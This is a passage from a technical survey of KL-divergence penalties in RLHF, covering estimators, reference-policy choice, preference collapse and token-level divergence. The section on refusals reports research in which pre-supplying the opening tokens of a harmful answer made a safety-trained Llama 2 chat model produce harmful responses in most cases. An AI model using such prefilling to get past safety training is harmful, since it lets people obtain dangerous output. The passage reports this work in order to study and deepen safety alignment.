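Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators*, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with checkable answers, at values of β from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimator and placement | Result in training |
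|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | stable |
| k1 as a loss | unstable in many runs |
| k3 in the reward | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 as a loss | stable |

The collapse fits the sign reversal in the two-answer example. Of the two stable options, k1 in the reward did better. For Qwen at β = 0.05, it beat k3 as a loss by an average of 6.2% on mathematics tests and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions that were unlike the training problems. For Llama, the gains were 15.9% on mathematics and 3.7% on the science questions. These are relative improvements, averaged over three seeds. Shah and colleagues examined the models' entropy and KL(π_ref‖π) and concluded that neither explained the difference.

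Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO at β = 0.5. Using k1 as a loss gave nearly the same results as using no penalty, whereas Shah and colleagues often saw it destabilise training. Both outcomes are consistent with a term whose gradient averages zero but adds noise, because some runs tolerate more noise than others. Liu and colleagues also found that k2 as a loss kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did, with less variable rewards. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) also found k2's gradients the most stable of the three, in models that do not generate text strictly from left to right.

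None of these experiments used a learned reward model with errors to exploit, so they are evidence about how faithfully each method applies the penalty, not about how well the penalty protects true quality.

The errors are easy to make and hard to notice. Tang and Munos found the affected loss designs in TRL and open-instruct, and Shah and colleagues list the settings that put k1 in the reward in three other open-source libraries. Lambert notes that practitioners watch the KL curve because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. That check would catch a reversed sign like the one in the GPT-2 experiments if the divergence grew, but the logged k3 value can be good even when following its gradient minimises something else. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* uses a term called k3+, which takes its value from k3 and its gradient from k2.

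### The exact divergence at each token

All three estimators use only the probabilities of the sampled token. But both models have already calculated probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, and Amini and colleagues use them all to calculate KL_t exactly at each position in a sampled response. In the two-answer example, with flattery at 50%, k1 returns 1.609 half the time and −0.588 the other half, while the exact calculation always gives 0.511.

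The method is a case of Rao-Blackwellisation, a standard statistical technique that replaces a random quantity with its average wherever that average can be computed. Amini and colleagues prove that the result is correct on average and never has a higher variance than k1. It is still an estimate because the beginnings of the responses are randomly sampled. In their tests on GPT-2 with a reward for positive film reviews, the method gave more stable estimates. Policies trained with the matching gradient were also more often among the best for their amount of divergence.

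With the exact sum, automatic differentiation also returns the true gradient of KL_t, because the average over next tokens is part of the formula. If the code uses the sum as a plain loss term, the gradient still omits each token's effect on later positions.

*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) used it that way to train an 11-billion-parameter Norwegian model. Native speakers preferred its fluency to that of a model trained on translated examples in 67.5% of comparisons, though the study did not isolate the effect of the KL estimate. Samuel and colleagues call the extra computation negligible because the policy has to process the text anyway. Liu and colleagues consider sums over the full vocabulary infeasible for large models because of memory. The disagreement is probably about what the code has to store. For a response of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary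 of 50,000, a full table of probabilities at four bytes each takes 200 megabytes per model, while storing only the chosen tokens' probabilities takes 4 kilobytes. Code can avoid most of this storage by calculating both tables together and discarding them, but not if it sends them between machines.

A compromise is to keep the K most probable tokens separate and merge the rest into one. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, proves that the merged estimate is too low by exactly the divergence within the merged group. The estimate therefore misses policy drift that consists only of changes among those rare tokens.

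### Length, padding and end tokens

The divergence between whole responses is a sum over tokens, but some code reports or penalises an average. A response of 500 tokens that diverges by 0.02 nats per token has a total divergence of 10 nats. At β = 0.01, penalising the sum lowers the reward by 0.1, while penalising the average lowers it by 0.0002. Using the average in the reward also lets a policy reduce its penalty by adding tokens on which the two models agree. Adding 500 such tokens halves the average but leaves the sum at 10 nats. Using the sum gives long responses a larger penalty, since each extra token usually adds some divergence.

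Dividing the loss by a token count is harmless if the code divides the reward term and the KL term by the same count. Shah and colleagues divide by all the tokens in a batch. Samuel and colleagues divide their reward term by the total length of the responses to a prompt, to avoid length bias. But if one term is an average and the other a sum, the effective β depends on the length of the response.

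Responses in a batch have different lengths, so the code fills the shorter ones with padding tokens to make a rectangular table. The models' probabilities for padding are meaningless, so the code has to leave them out of the sum, along with those for the prompt's tokens. It also has to assign the reward model's score to the last real token, not the last column of the table. The end-of-response token does belong in the sum. Amini and colleagues treat it as one more symbol in the vocabulary, after which no other symbol can follow and both models assign identical probabilities. In the example it contributes 0.405 of the 1.44 nats. Code that drops it along with the padding would let the policy change when it stops writing without a penalty, which matters if the reward model favours long answers.

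### Samples from an older policy

The derivations above assume on-policy samples, which are generated by the current policy. That is strictly true only for the first step on a new batch. In asynchronous training, where some machines generate responses while others update the policy, the samples may come from a policy that is many updates old. Zhang adds that sampling settings and rounding in the generation software can change the probabilities even when generation and training use the same parameters.

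The standard correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each sample by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was sampled. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, examine which weighting gives each form of the penalty its exact gradient. According to Shah and colleagues' summary, the exact gradient for token-level KL(π‖π_ref) comes from multiplying k1 or k3 by the token's ratio and putting the product in the loss. This works even for k1 because the software also differentiates the current policy's probability in the ratio, which restores the missing part of the gradient. Liu and colleagues propose turning the loss term into its equivalent factor on ∇log π and applying PPO's ratio and clipping to it, and observe that most code omits this.

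The exact correction is impractical for whole responses because a few samples would dominate every update. A response's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so if each of 1,000 tokens becomes only 1% more probable, the product is about 21,000.

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, found that the KL penalty offers a way around this. They asked which updates on old samples at least leave the best policy alone once training has reached it. Without a penalty, only the ratios for whole responses can do this. With one, there is another option, which follows from the formula for the tilted policy π*. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

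r(y) − β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) = β log Z

The right-hand side is the same for every response. In the two-answer example at β = 1, the best policy gives the flattering answer 23% of the time, and the penalised reward is 0.159 for both answers. If the code subtracts the average penalised reward of a group of responses, as GRPO does with its rewards, every response has an advantage of zero at π*. This is true whichever policy generated the responses, so no ratios are needed.

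The guarantee covers only the stopping point, π*. Away from π*, the update on old samples is not the true gradient, and the proof of its performance with limited data requires the samples to cover everything the learned policy might do. The result also explains an apparent conflict over k2. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* lists k2's gradient as biased on old samples, while Tang and Munos say that a squared log-ratio is the only penalty that preserves the best policy in this setting. Both can be true because an update can be biased before it reaches the right stopping point. In practice, Shah and colleagues found that, at β = 0.005, k1 in the reward and k3 as a loss both stabilised asynchronous runs that were unstable with no penalty.

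Zhang's method, KLPO, avoids ratios differently. It fits the current policy's log-ratio directly to the value given by the tilting formula, using the squared error over the old samples. But it measures KL divergence from the policy that generated those samples and needs no separate reference model, so, like PPO's clipping, it does not keep the policy near a fixed starting point.

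## Choosing the reference policy: pretrained or supervised fine-tuned

The KL penalty compares the policy with a frozen reference model. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists two candidates for this model: a copy of the SFT model and the pretrained model it was fine-tuned from. Developers usually choose the SFT model. *Clearing the FoG* (October 2026), a paper on agents that retrieve evidence from knowledge graphs, still penalises divergence from the SFT model, using the k3 estimator and a coefficient of 0.03.

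### What the choice decides

The KL penalty is zero when the policy behaves exactly like the reference, so the choice of reference determines which behaviour goes unpenalized. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Suppose a pretrained model answers such requests directly 2% of the time and a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model does so 90% of the time. A policy that always answers directly then has a KL divergence of at least 3.9 nats from the pretrained model, but it can be as little as 0.1 nats from the SFT model.

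Whether those 3.9 nats matter depends on how the developers set the penalty's strength. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, they lower the reward by 0.08 points, which is small compared with the benefit of learning to answer at all. With a KL target of 6 nats, they would account for about two thirds of that target before the answers got any better.

The choice of reference also determines whether the penalty keeps the policy near the responses the reward model was trained on. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) justifies the penalty by noting that the preference model can be more accurate on the reference policy's responses, for instance because that policy generated the training data. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) points out that staying near the reference does not keep a policy near the preference data unless the labelled responses came from the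 reference. By this argument, the best reference is the model that wrote the responses people compared. For InstructGPT, those responses came mostly from supervised policies, and for the GPT-2 policies that Ziegler and colleagues trained on a fixed set of comparisons, they came from the reference model before any reinforcement learning. A developer who downloads a reward model trained on another system's responses may have no suitable reference.

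The reference can also change between rounds of training. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), the first round used the SFT model as the reference, and the second used the policy produced by the first. Each round therefore starts from zero divergence, and the objective does not limit the total distance from the SFT model.

### A closer reference and a broader one

Labelers rated GPT-3's responses lowest, then GPT-3's with a carefully written prompt, then the SFT model's, then those of the policies trained with reinforcement learning. An SFT reference is therefore much closer to what people want than a pretrained one.

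The SFT model is also narrower than the pretrained model. Ouyang and colleagues measured how evenly each model divides its probability between two sentences that differ only in a pronoun, where 1 bit is a perfectly even split. At 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 averaged 0.735 bits and the SFT model averaged 0.503. They saw no clear pattern in the direction of these preferences, but the SFT model was more certain of them.

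Supervised fine-tuning can also remove abilities. It lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's SQuAD score from 58.9 to 46.6, and the score after reinforcement learning was 48.1. Staying close to an SFT reference could not be expected to reverse this loss. At 175 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning lowered the score much less, from 69.8 to 65.9, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 52.0.

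### The summarizers that copied

Ziegler and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for summarization from two starting points, pretrained GPT-2 and GPT-2 after supervised fine-tuning on human-written summaries. In each case the starting model was also the reference policy.

| | From pretrained GPT-2 (Reddit / news) | From supervised GPT-2 (Reddit / news) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences copied from the source | 71% / 98% | 6% / 30% |
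| Labelers' choices between the two | 80% / 74% | 20% / 26% |
| Accurate summaries, out of 30 | 26 / 29 | 11 / 20 |
| Average ROUGE score | 11.2 / 28.7 | 12.5 / 31.6 |

The model with the supervised start scored better on ROUGE, which measures overlap in wording with a human-written summary, but labelers strongly preferred the copying model. They preferred a program that copied the first three sentences of the source over both the copying model's Reddit summaries, by 55% to 45%, and its news summaries, by 60% to 40%.

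Which reference was better depends on whether the labelers were right, and the researchers thought they weren't. But the researchers' own accuracy check also favours the policy that copied. The supervised model paraphrased badly even before reinforcement learning, often swapping names or merging sentences in ways that made them false. At that stage, 8 of its 30 Reddit summaries and 19 of its 30 news summaries were accurate. Training against human preferences raised those numbers only to 11 and 20, and the policy kept most of its reference's faults along with its style.

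It is less clear why starting from the pretrained model led to so much copying. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model sometimes copied, was accurate when it did, and so earned reward for it. But before reinforcement learning, the pretrained and supervised models were about equally likely to begin a summary with the source's first three words (1.3% and 1.5% on Reddit, 10.4% and 9.4% on news). Afterward, the rates rose to 28.3% for the pretrained start and 7.9% for the supervised start on Reddit, and to 77.6% and 16.6% on news. Opening words may be a poor guide to how readily a model copies a whole sentence. The experiment also changed the starting point and the reference together, so its results don't show which of them caused the extra copying.

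### Changing only the reference

Ouyang and colleagues initialized their policy from a supervised fine-tuned model, but in one set of runs they penalized its divergence from pretrained GPT-3. Such a policy starts some distance from its reference, and a strong penalty pulls it back toward GPT-3's behavior, including its tendency to continue a request instead of answering it.

These were the runs in which a higher β failed to restore the reading-test scores. GPT-3 scored higher on these tests, so one might expect regularizing toward it to help, but the team reports in one sentence that the two references gave similar results. The comparison covers two reading tests, and the team did not publish human ratings of policies trained with each reference.

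They also varied the supervised starting model, training it for one or two passes over the demonstrations and mixing in 0%, 10% or 50% pretraining text. The 10% mix did slightly better, but the final policies' ratings were not very sensitive to any of these choices. Ziegler and colleagues' summarizers had very different outcomes, and the contrast suggests that the model training starts from matters more than the model the penalty refers to, at least when β is small.

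### Reinforcement learning without the supervised step

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 skipped supervised fine-tuning, with mixed results. They are only indirect evidence about which reference to choose, because they change the starting point and some of them may use no KL penalty.

The failures happen because reinforcement learning makes a model's better responses more probable, so it needs some responses that are better than others. If a model makes a valid attempt once in 1,000 tries, a group of eight samples contains no valid attempt 99% of the time, and the rewards carry almost no information. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools, and its reward collapsed to nearly zero unless the model had supervised training first. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter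 Llama model to write diagrams of business processes. Without supervised training on the format, the model settled at a syntax score of 0.664, below every run that had it, although its simplicity score was a reasonable 0.885. Both models had already been through general post-training but lacked practice at the particular task. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) found that a base model could hardly learn by reinforcement learning alone, and shows a run in which the reward rose while the success rate stayed low.

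On tasks that the base model can already attempt, skipping supervised fine-tuning can work well. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model to write very long texts. Reinforcement learning gave it a rating of 1221 on a writing benchmark, against 964 for supervised fine-tuning of the same model. After further pretraining, the ratings were 1447 and 971. *RLSR* (2025) used supervised fine-tuning examples as a source of reward rather than training the model to imitate them. It beat supervised fine-tuning on 9 to 16 of 18 benchmarks, depending on the model and dataset. These comparisons don't show that reinforcement learning alone beats doing both. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that doing both typically gives the best results when developers can train a reliable reward model.

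The kind of supervised training matters too. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) warns that a high score after supervised fine-tuning can be misleading. Short examples that resemble what the model already writes are easy to learn but are not the best preparation for reinforcement learning, while more diverse examples can give a lower initial score. *PriFT* (2026) uses the pretrained model's own probabilities to guide supervised fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, an 8-billion-parameter model prepared this way averaged 47.65 over 16 attempts per problem, 4.98 points above the best alternative. These results favour a starting model that has learned the task while keeping as much as possible of the pretrained model's breadth, which would also be a sensible aim for a reference.

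In Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, the reference policy fell between a pretrained model and a supervised fine-tuned one. They trained GPT-2 further on novels before reinforcement learning, so the KL penalty kept the policy close to ordinary fiction rather than to web text in general.

### The temperature of the reference

Two reference policies with the same parameters can differ if they use different sampling temperatures, T. A language model computes a score for each token, then converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a T below 1 before this conversion shifts probability toward the likelier tokens, and is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Ziegler and colleagues did this to improve the quality of the text, using T = 0.7 for the style tasks and Reddit summaries and T = 0.5 for news. They built the division into the model, so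 the sharpened version was both the starting policy and the reference.

Take a position where the unmodified model gives three possible tokens 60%, 30% and 10%:

| T | Token A | Token B | Token C | Divergence if the policy always picks C, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 2.30 |
| 0.7 | 69.0% | 25.6% | 5.3% | 2.93 |
| 0.5 | 78.3% | 19.6% | 2.2% | 3.83 |

Lowering the reference's temperature increases the penalty for unusual choices and reduces it for common ones. At T = 0.5, a policy identical to the unmodified model would be 0.12 nats from the reference at this position, or about 9 nats over a 75-token summary if every position were like it. A reported divergence is therefore hard to interpret without the reference's temperature. Code that samples the policy at 0.7 but calculates both models' probabilities at 1 has a related problem, because its samples don't come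 from the distribution it is training.

### What a correct reward cannot undo

The optimal policy π* is the reference tilted by the reward, so it inherits the reference's preferences even if the reward is perfect. Suppose that response b is better than response a but rarer under the reference. π* gives b the higher probability only if

r(b) − r(a) > β log(π_ref(a) / π_ref(b))

If the reference prefers a to b by 99 to 1, then at β = 1, π* prefers b only if its reward exceeds a's by more than 4.6 points, which corresponds to labelers choosing b over a 99% of the time. At β = 0.02, the reward gap only has to exceed 0.09, which corresponds to labelers choosing b 52.3% of the time. With the small coefficients that developers usually choose, the reward outweighs all but the most extreme preferences of the reference.

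The policy still has to sample b during training, though. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, study a reference that has nearly lost a good behaviour through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one and tends to drop rare behaviours. Developers often use the distilled model as the reference for preference training. If that model almost never produces a good response, the policy rarely samples it, and the penalty is large when it does.

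They tested this first on points in a plane, with a reward that was correct by construction and peaked at 10 in one target cluster. The true distribution had eight clusters, the broad reference had six, and the distilled reference had three or four. They ran PPO at a range of values of β, with 20 random seeds for each. Training against the broad reference and distilling afterwards almost always gave higher final rewards, with less variation, than distilling first. Training for longer did not close the gap. The size of the penalty partly explains this, since at β = 0.5 a log-ratio of 20 nats gives a penalty of 10, equal to the maximum reward.

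The pattern held for small language models, but the broad reference had 360 million parameters and the distilled one 135 million, so that experiment doesn't separate breadth from size. Cha and Cho also didn't compare a pretrained model with its SFT version. Supervised fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples could make a model lose rare behaviours in the same way, which is a reason to use broad examples or fine-tune only lightly.

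### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues object to this inheritance because they think the policy should be split in the same proportion as the labelers. At β = 1, that happens only when the reference is evenly split. If the labelers are divided 50–50 and the reference 90–10, the policy will also be divided 90–10.

In the proof of preference collapse, the policy's share for one of the two answers approaches 0% or 100% as the reference's does, for any fixed reward gap. Xiao and colleagues also show that the reference's odds remain in the formula when the KL divergence is replaced with any other f-divergence. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses "preference collapse" differently, for the distribution collapse that happens without a penalty, whereas Xiao and colleagues use it for a bias that comes from the penalty.

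To find out whether real reference models are so lopsided, they sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is the cause, because each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1.

Xiao and colleagues' remedy removes the reference and rewards the policy's entropy instead, so that each response's probability is proportional to exp(r). On OPT-1.3B this produced nonsense. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it chooses among at each step, was over 2,300, compared with about 7 under a KL penalty. They explain that most token sequences are meaningless and that the reward model may not score them reliably. They then used the entropy term only for text that the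 reference gives a high enough probability, and the KL term for the rest.

This version reduced the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's, measured as a KL divergence, from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama at β = 1 and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT at β = 0.1. In the Llama runs, responses also became longer, with the average rising from 108 tokens to 254, and less varied as measured by entropy, which fell from 1.05 to 0.79. The ordinary KL-penalised Llama policy had barely moved from its reference, at a distance of only 0.01, so the 2.23 mostly reflects the reference's own preferences. It is little evidence of what penalised training does when β is small enough for the policy to change.

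The measurement also compares two exact texts, while the fairness argument is about opinions. Suppose that, in Xiao and colleagues' example of a request to suggest a drink, the reference recommends tea in one sentence 40% of the time and coffee in 600 different sentences, each 0.1% of the time. The reference prefers the tea sentence to any one coffee sentence by 400 to 1, which looks like collapse, yet it recommends coffee more often. If all the sentences earn the same reward, the policy that matches the reward exactly gives each of them the same probability and recommends tea about once in 600 requests. How often the policy expresses an opinion then depends on the number of ways to phrase it. The reference's probabilities are a biased way to weigh phrasings, but some weighting is necessary. Xiao and colleagues' second version again gets it from the reference.

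A later experiment is evidence against dropping the reference. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using either a KL penalty toward the SFT model or an entropy bonus adjusted for length. At a learning rate (training step size) that works well with the KL penalty, all the entropy runs quickly overoptimized, whatever the size of the bonus. Lower learning rates stabilized the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models, but the 1-billion-parameter model did equally well with no bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model beat its SFT starting point with the KL penalty but never with an entropy bonus. Each setting had a single run, and another language model judged the summaries, so the differences between sizes may be noise.

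## Where in a response the divergence falls

The choice of reference policy does not determine where in a response the policy diverges from it. Ten nats of divergence can come from small changes in the probabilities of hundreds of tokens, or from two or three tokens that the reference would hardly ever have chosen. Researchers have studied this by comparing finished models with their pretrained versions token by token. Many of these comparisons measure the combined effect of all training after pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning, rather than the effect of reinforcement learning under a KL penalty alone.

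### Measuring the shift at each token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had a chat model answer a question by always picking its most probable next token. They then ran the question and answer through the base model, the pretrained model the chat model came from, and recorded its next-token probabilities at each position. This gives two measurements per position, KL_t with the base model as the reference, and the base rank, which is the rank of the chat model's chosen token among the base model's candidates. They called a position unshifted if the base rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is greater than 3.

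They tested 1,000 questions. For three pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, Lin and colleagues give these shares:

| Base model and chat model | Training after pretraining | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Llama 2 Chat | supervised fine-tuning and RLHF | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama 2, Vicuna | supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
| Mistral, Mistral Instruct | supervised fine-tuning | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% |

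When asked for the smallest breed of dog, the Llama chat model wrote "Chihuahua" at an unshifted position, and most of the facts about the dog's size were also at unshifted positions. The tokens that shifted most often were greetings, connectives and refusal words, such as "Thank", "Hello", "However" and "cannot", along with the marker that ends a response. The shift faded over the course of the response, with KL_t falling and the average base rank dropping below 5 soon after the fifth token. Late in the response, the base model's probability for the chosen token could come close to 1.

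Base rank misses changes in probability that leave the most likely token the same. If only two tokens are possible and training raises the likelier one from 60% to 99%, the divergence is 0.46 nats, but the position counts as unshifted. Lin and colleagues gave the chat models their official prompt format and the base models a plainer one, so some of the divergence at the first few positions may come from this difference in prompts.

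### Refusals and the first few words

In refusals, the divergence is most sharply concentrated in the first few tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. They ran these answers through the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, and found that the two versions of each model diverged much more at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

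The Llama chat model began 96.1% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" when it wrote the whole reply. To test how much depends on such openings, Qi and colleagues supplied the first words, let the model write the rest, and had GPT-4 judge whether the result was harmful.

| Llama 2 7B version | Opening supplied | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Base | none | 68.6% |
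| Base | "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% |
| Chat | none | 0% |
| Chat | first 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% |
| Chat | first 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% |

Starting the response with a five-word refusal made a model with no safety training almost as safe as the chat model. The chat model lost much of the effect of its safety training when its response began with five tokens of a harmful answer.

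Qi and colleagues attribute this to RLHF scoring only the responses the policy writes. A policy that always opens with a refusal almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so training has little effect on what it would do there. The KL penalty has the same gap, because it too averages over the policy's own responses. If the policy starts a harmful answer once in 1,000 replies, a change of 5 nats inside that answer adds only 0.005 nats to the average. Safer behaviour deep in a response would therefore barely increase the penalty, but it would barely increase the average reward either.

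Different training data can extend the change to later tokens. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on 256 examples, half of which began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before switching to a refusal. The divergence at later positions rose. When they again supplied 5 to 40 harmful tokens, the model produced harmful responses at most 4.5% of the time.

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues also describe safety changes that concentrate in early positions, but newer training methods change later positions too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe responses. Over positions 20 to 100, suppression averaged 9.0 with its staged method and 3.3 with standard direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses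 without a separate reward model. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, found high divergence throughout the trained models' responses to safety prompts and very low divergence on general prompts.

### Surface style or decisive words

One interpretation of these measurements is that post-training mostly teaches style (greetings, disclaimers, stock refusals), while the substance comes from pretraining. Another is that post-training changes a few tokens that determine the rest of the response.

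Measuring divergence token by token cannot settle this, because the base model is given everything the chat model has written so far. If the word "Sorry" turns an answer into a refusal, the base model will also continue it as a refusal, so later positions will show little divergence even though the whole response has changed. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise attributes the fading shift to the growing context, which gradually makes up for the difference between the two models.

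Lin and colleagues favour the first reading, and they supported it with a test that involved no training. They gave base models a page of instructions and three sample exchanges in the style of a chat assistant, then had GPT models grade the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factual accuracy and engagement. The untuned Llama 2 7B's average score rose from 2.90 to 4.33, close to the chat version's 4.47. With the same prompt, the untuned Mistral model scored 4.63, above its fine-tuned version's 4.44. This is good evidence that the base models already had most of what these questions required, but weaker evidence that the rest is only style, since the three samples also show how to handle a request. Lin and colleagues add that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

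Mathematics gives a cleaner test, because answers are right or wrong and style earns no reward. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with versions trained from them by reinforcement learning, with no supervised step in between. The divergence peaked at the first two positions and stayed small afterwards. Giving the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model just two opening tokens (a full stop with a blank line, and "Okay") raised its accuracy on 500 competition problems from 42% to 78%. The version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%.

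The choice of opening word hardly matters. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in the data used for a late stage of Olmo's training. When researchers replaced it with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model, opening with "Chicken" gave 37.2% accuracy, compared with 2.4% for the model trained on the unedited data. The word's position matters more, since in another test, inserting "Okay" at the first or second paragraph gave 69–71%, while inserting it at the third to sixth gave 23–30%, worse than no cue.

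An opening word can determine how well a model reasons, but it doesn't always account for most of the improvement from training. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 120 problems from AIME, a hard American school competition. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed.

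| Who chooses the tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, after the opening word "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, with the trained model's token wherever top choices differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The substitutions affected about 4% of positions, or about 250 tokens in a 6,200-token response, and recovered 90.5% of the gain. The opening word alone recovered 35%. The smaller effect of the opening may be due to the harder problems, the smaller model or the tighter limit on response length.

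The reverse experiment gives a similar result. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that reinforcement learning had raised from 8% to about 25% accuracy on the 2024 AIME. Restoring the base model's choices at about 5% of positions, some 29 tokens per response, cut accuracy back to 8%. The substituted words were mostly reasonable, and a human reader would often have noticed no change in meaning.

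Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, report that replacing the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two disagree reproduces the trained model's accuracy exactly. This is true by construction, because they always picked the most probable token, so the swaps recreate the trained model's answer word for word. The more informative results are that only 1.0% to 4.1% of positions needed a swap, the new token was on average about the base model's second choice, and random swaps from the base model's top 20 candidates did not help.

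These experiments favour the second reading. Much of the ability is already in the base model, as the first reading holds, but connectives and opening words are not merely stylistic. *ReMiT* (2026) found the advantage of a model trained by reinforcement learning at words such as "Therefore" and "So", the kind of word that Lin and colleagues class as stylistic. "However" may be only a habit of phrasing in a chat answer, but in a proof it can mark the point where the model identifies a mistake.

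*Sparse but Critical* found that supervised fine-tuning shifted many more positions than reinforcement learning did. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) and *The Imitation Game* (2026) also found larger shifts after supervised fine-tuning. The KL penalty is not needed to explain the difference, because one model in *Sparse but Critical* was trained without it and still barely diverged from the base model at more than 83% of positions.

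### What a sum and an average record

The KL penalty is a sum over tokens, so if a policy changes only the opening of a response and then continues as the reference would, the later tokens add nothing to the penalty, even if the new opening changes what they say. In Wang and colleagues' training runs, the effective opening had a probability of 0.14 before reinforcement learning and 0.65 after. A policy that always used that opening and otherwise copied the base model would have a KL divergence from it of log(1/0.14), or about 2 nats. If a correct answer has a reward of 1, the rise in accuracy from 42% to 78% adds 0.36 to the expected reward, so the penalty would outweigh the gain only if β were above about 0.18, which is well above most published values.

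Suppose a response has 200 tokens that each diverge by 0.01 nats and one that diverges by 5. A policy diverges by 0.01 nats when it turns the reference's 50–50 choice into 57–43, and by 5 nats when it always picks a token that the reference would pick once in 148 times. The total is 200 × 0.01 + 5 = 7 nats, and the average is 7/201 = 0.035 nats per token.

| Response | Total, nats | Average per token, nats |
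|---|---|---|
| 201 tokens at 0.01 | 2.01 | 0.010 |
| 200 tokens at 0.01 and one at 5 | 7.00 | 0.035 |
| 2,001 tokens at 0.01 | 20.01 | 0.010 |
| 2,000 tokens at 0.01 and one at 5 | 25.00 | 0.012 |

The total KL includes the decisive token's full divergence, but the penalty does not prevent the policy from choosing that token. At β = 0.02, its 5 nats subtract 0.1 from the reward, so the policy still benefits if the token raises the reward model's score by more than 0.1. Five hundred tokens at 0.01 nats each would reduce the reward by the same amount, even though they might only reflect slightly different choices of synonyms.

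In the long response, the decisive token raises the average KL only from 0.010 to 0.012 nats per token, a difference that a developer watching a training log could easily mistake for noise. A controller that keeps the average between 0.10 and 0.20 nats per token, like the one in Pixelis, would lower β in all four cases.

Total KL also grows with length, so the long response with no decisive token has almost three times the total of the short response that has one. A controller with a target of 6 nats would therefore raise β faster for the harmless drift. Recording the largest KL_t in each response, or the average at each position, would distinguish these cases with little extra computation.

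### Weighting the penalty by position

A developer can also penalize changes to early tokens more heavily than changes to later ones. Qi and colleagues did this to protect a safety-trained model from later fine-tuning. They derived their objective from reinforcement learning with a separate KL coefficient β_t at each position, which they set to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Like ordinary fine-tuning, the objective raises the probability of each token in the training examples, but the update for a token shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it was under the original model. Once the token is 2 nats more probable, the update is 4% of its size in ordinary fine-tuning at β_t = 2, but 90% at β_t = 0.1.

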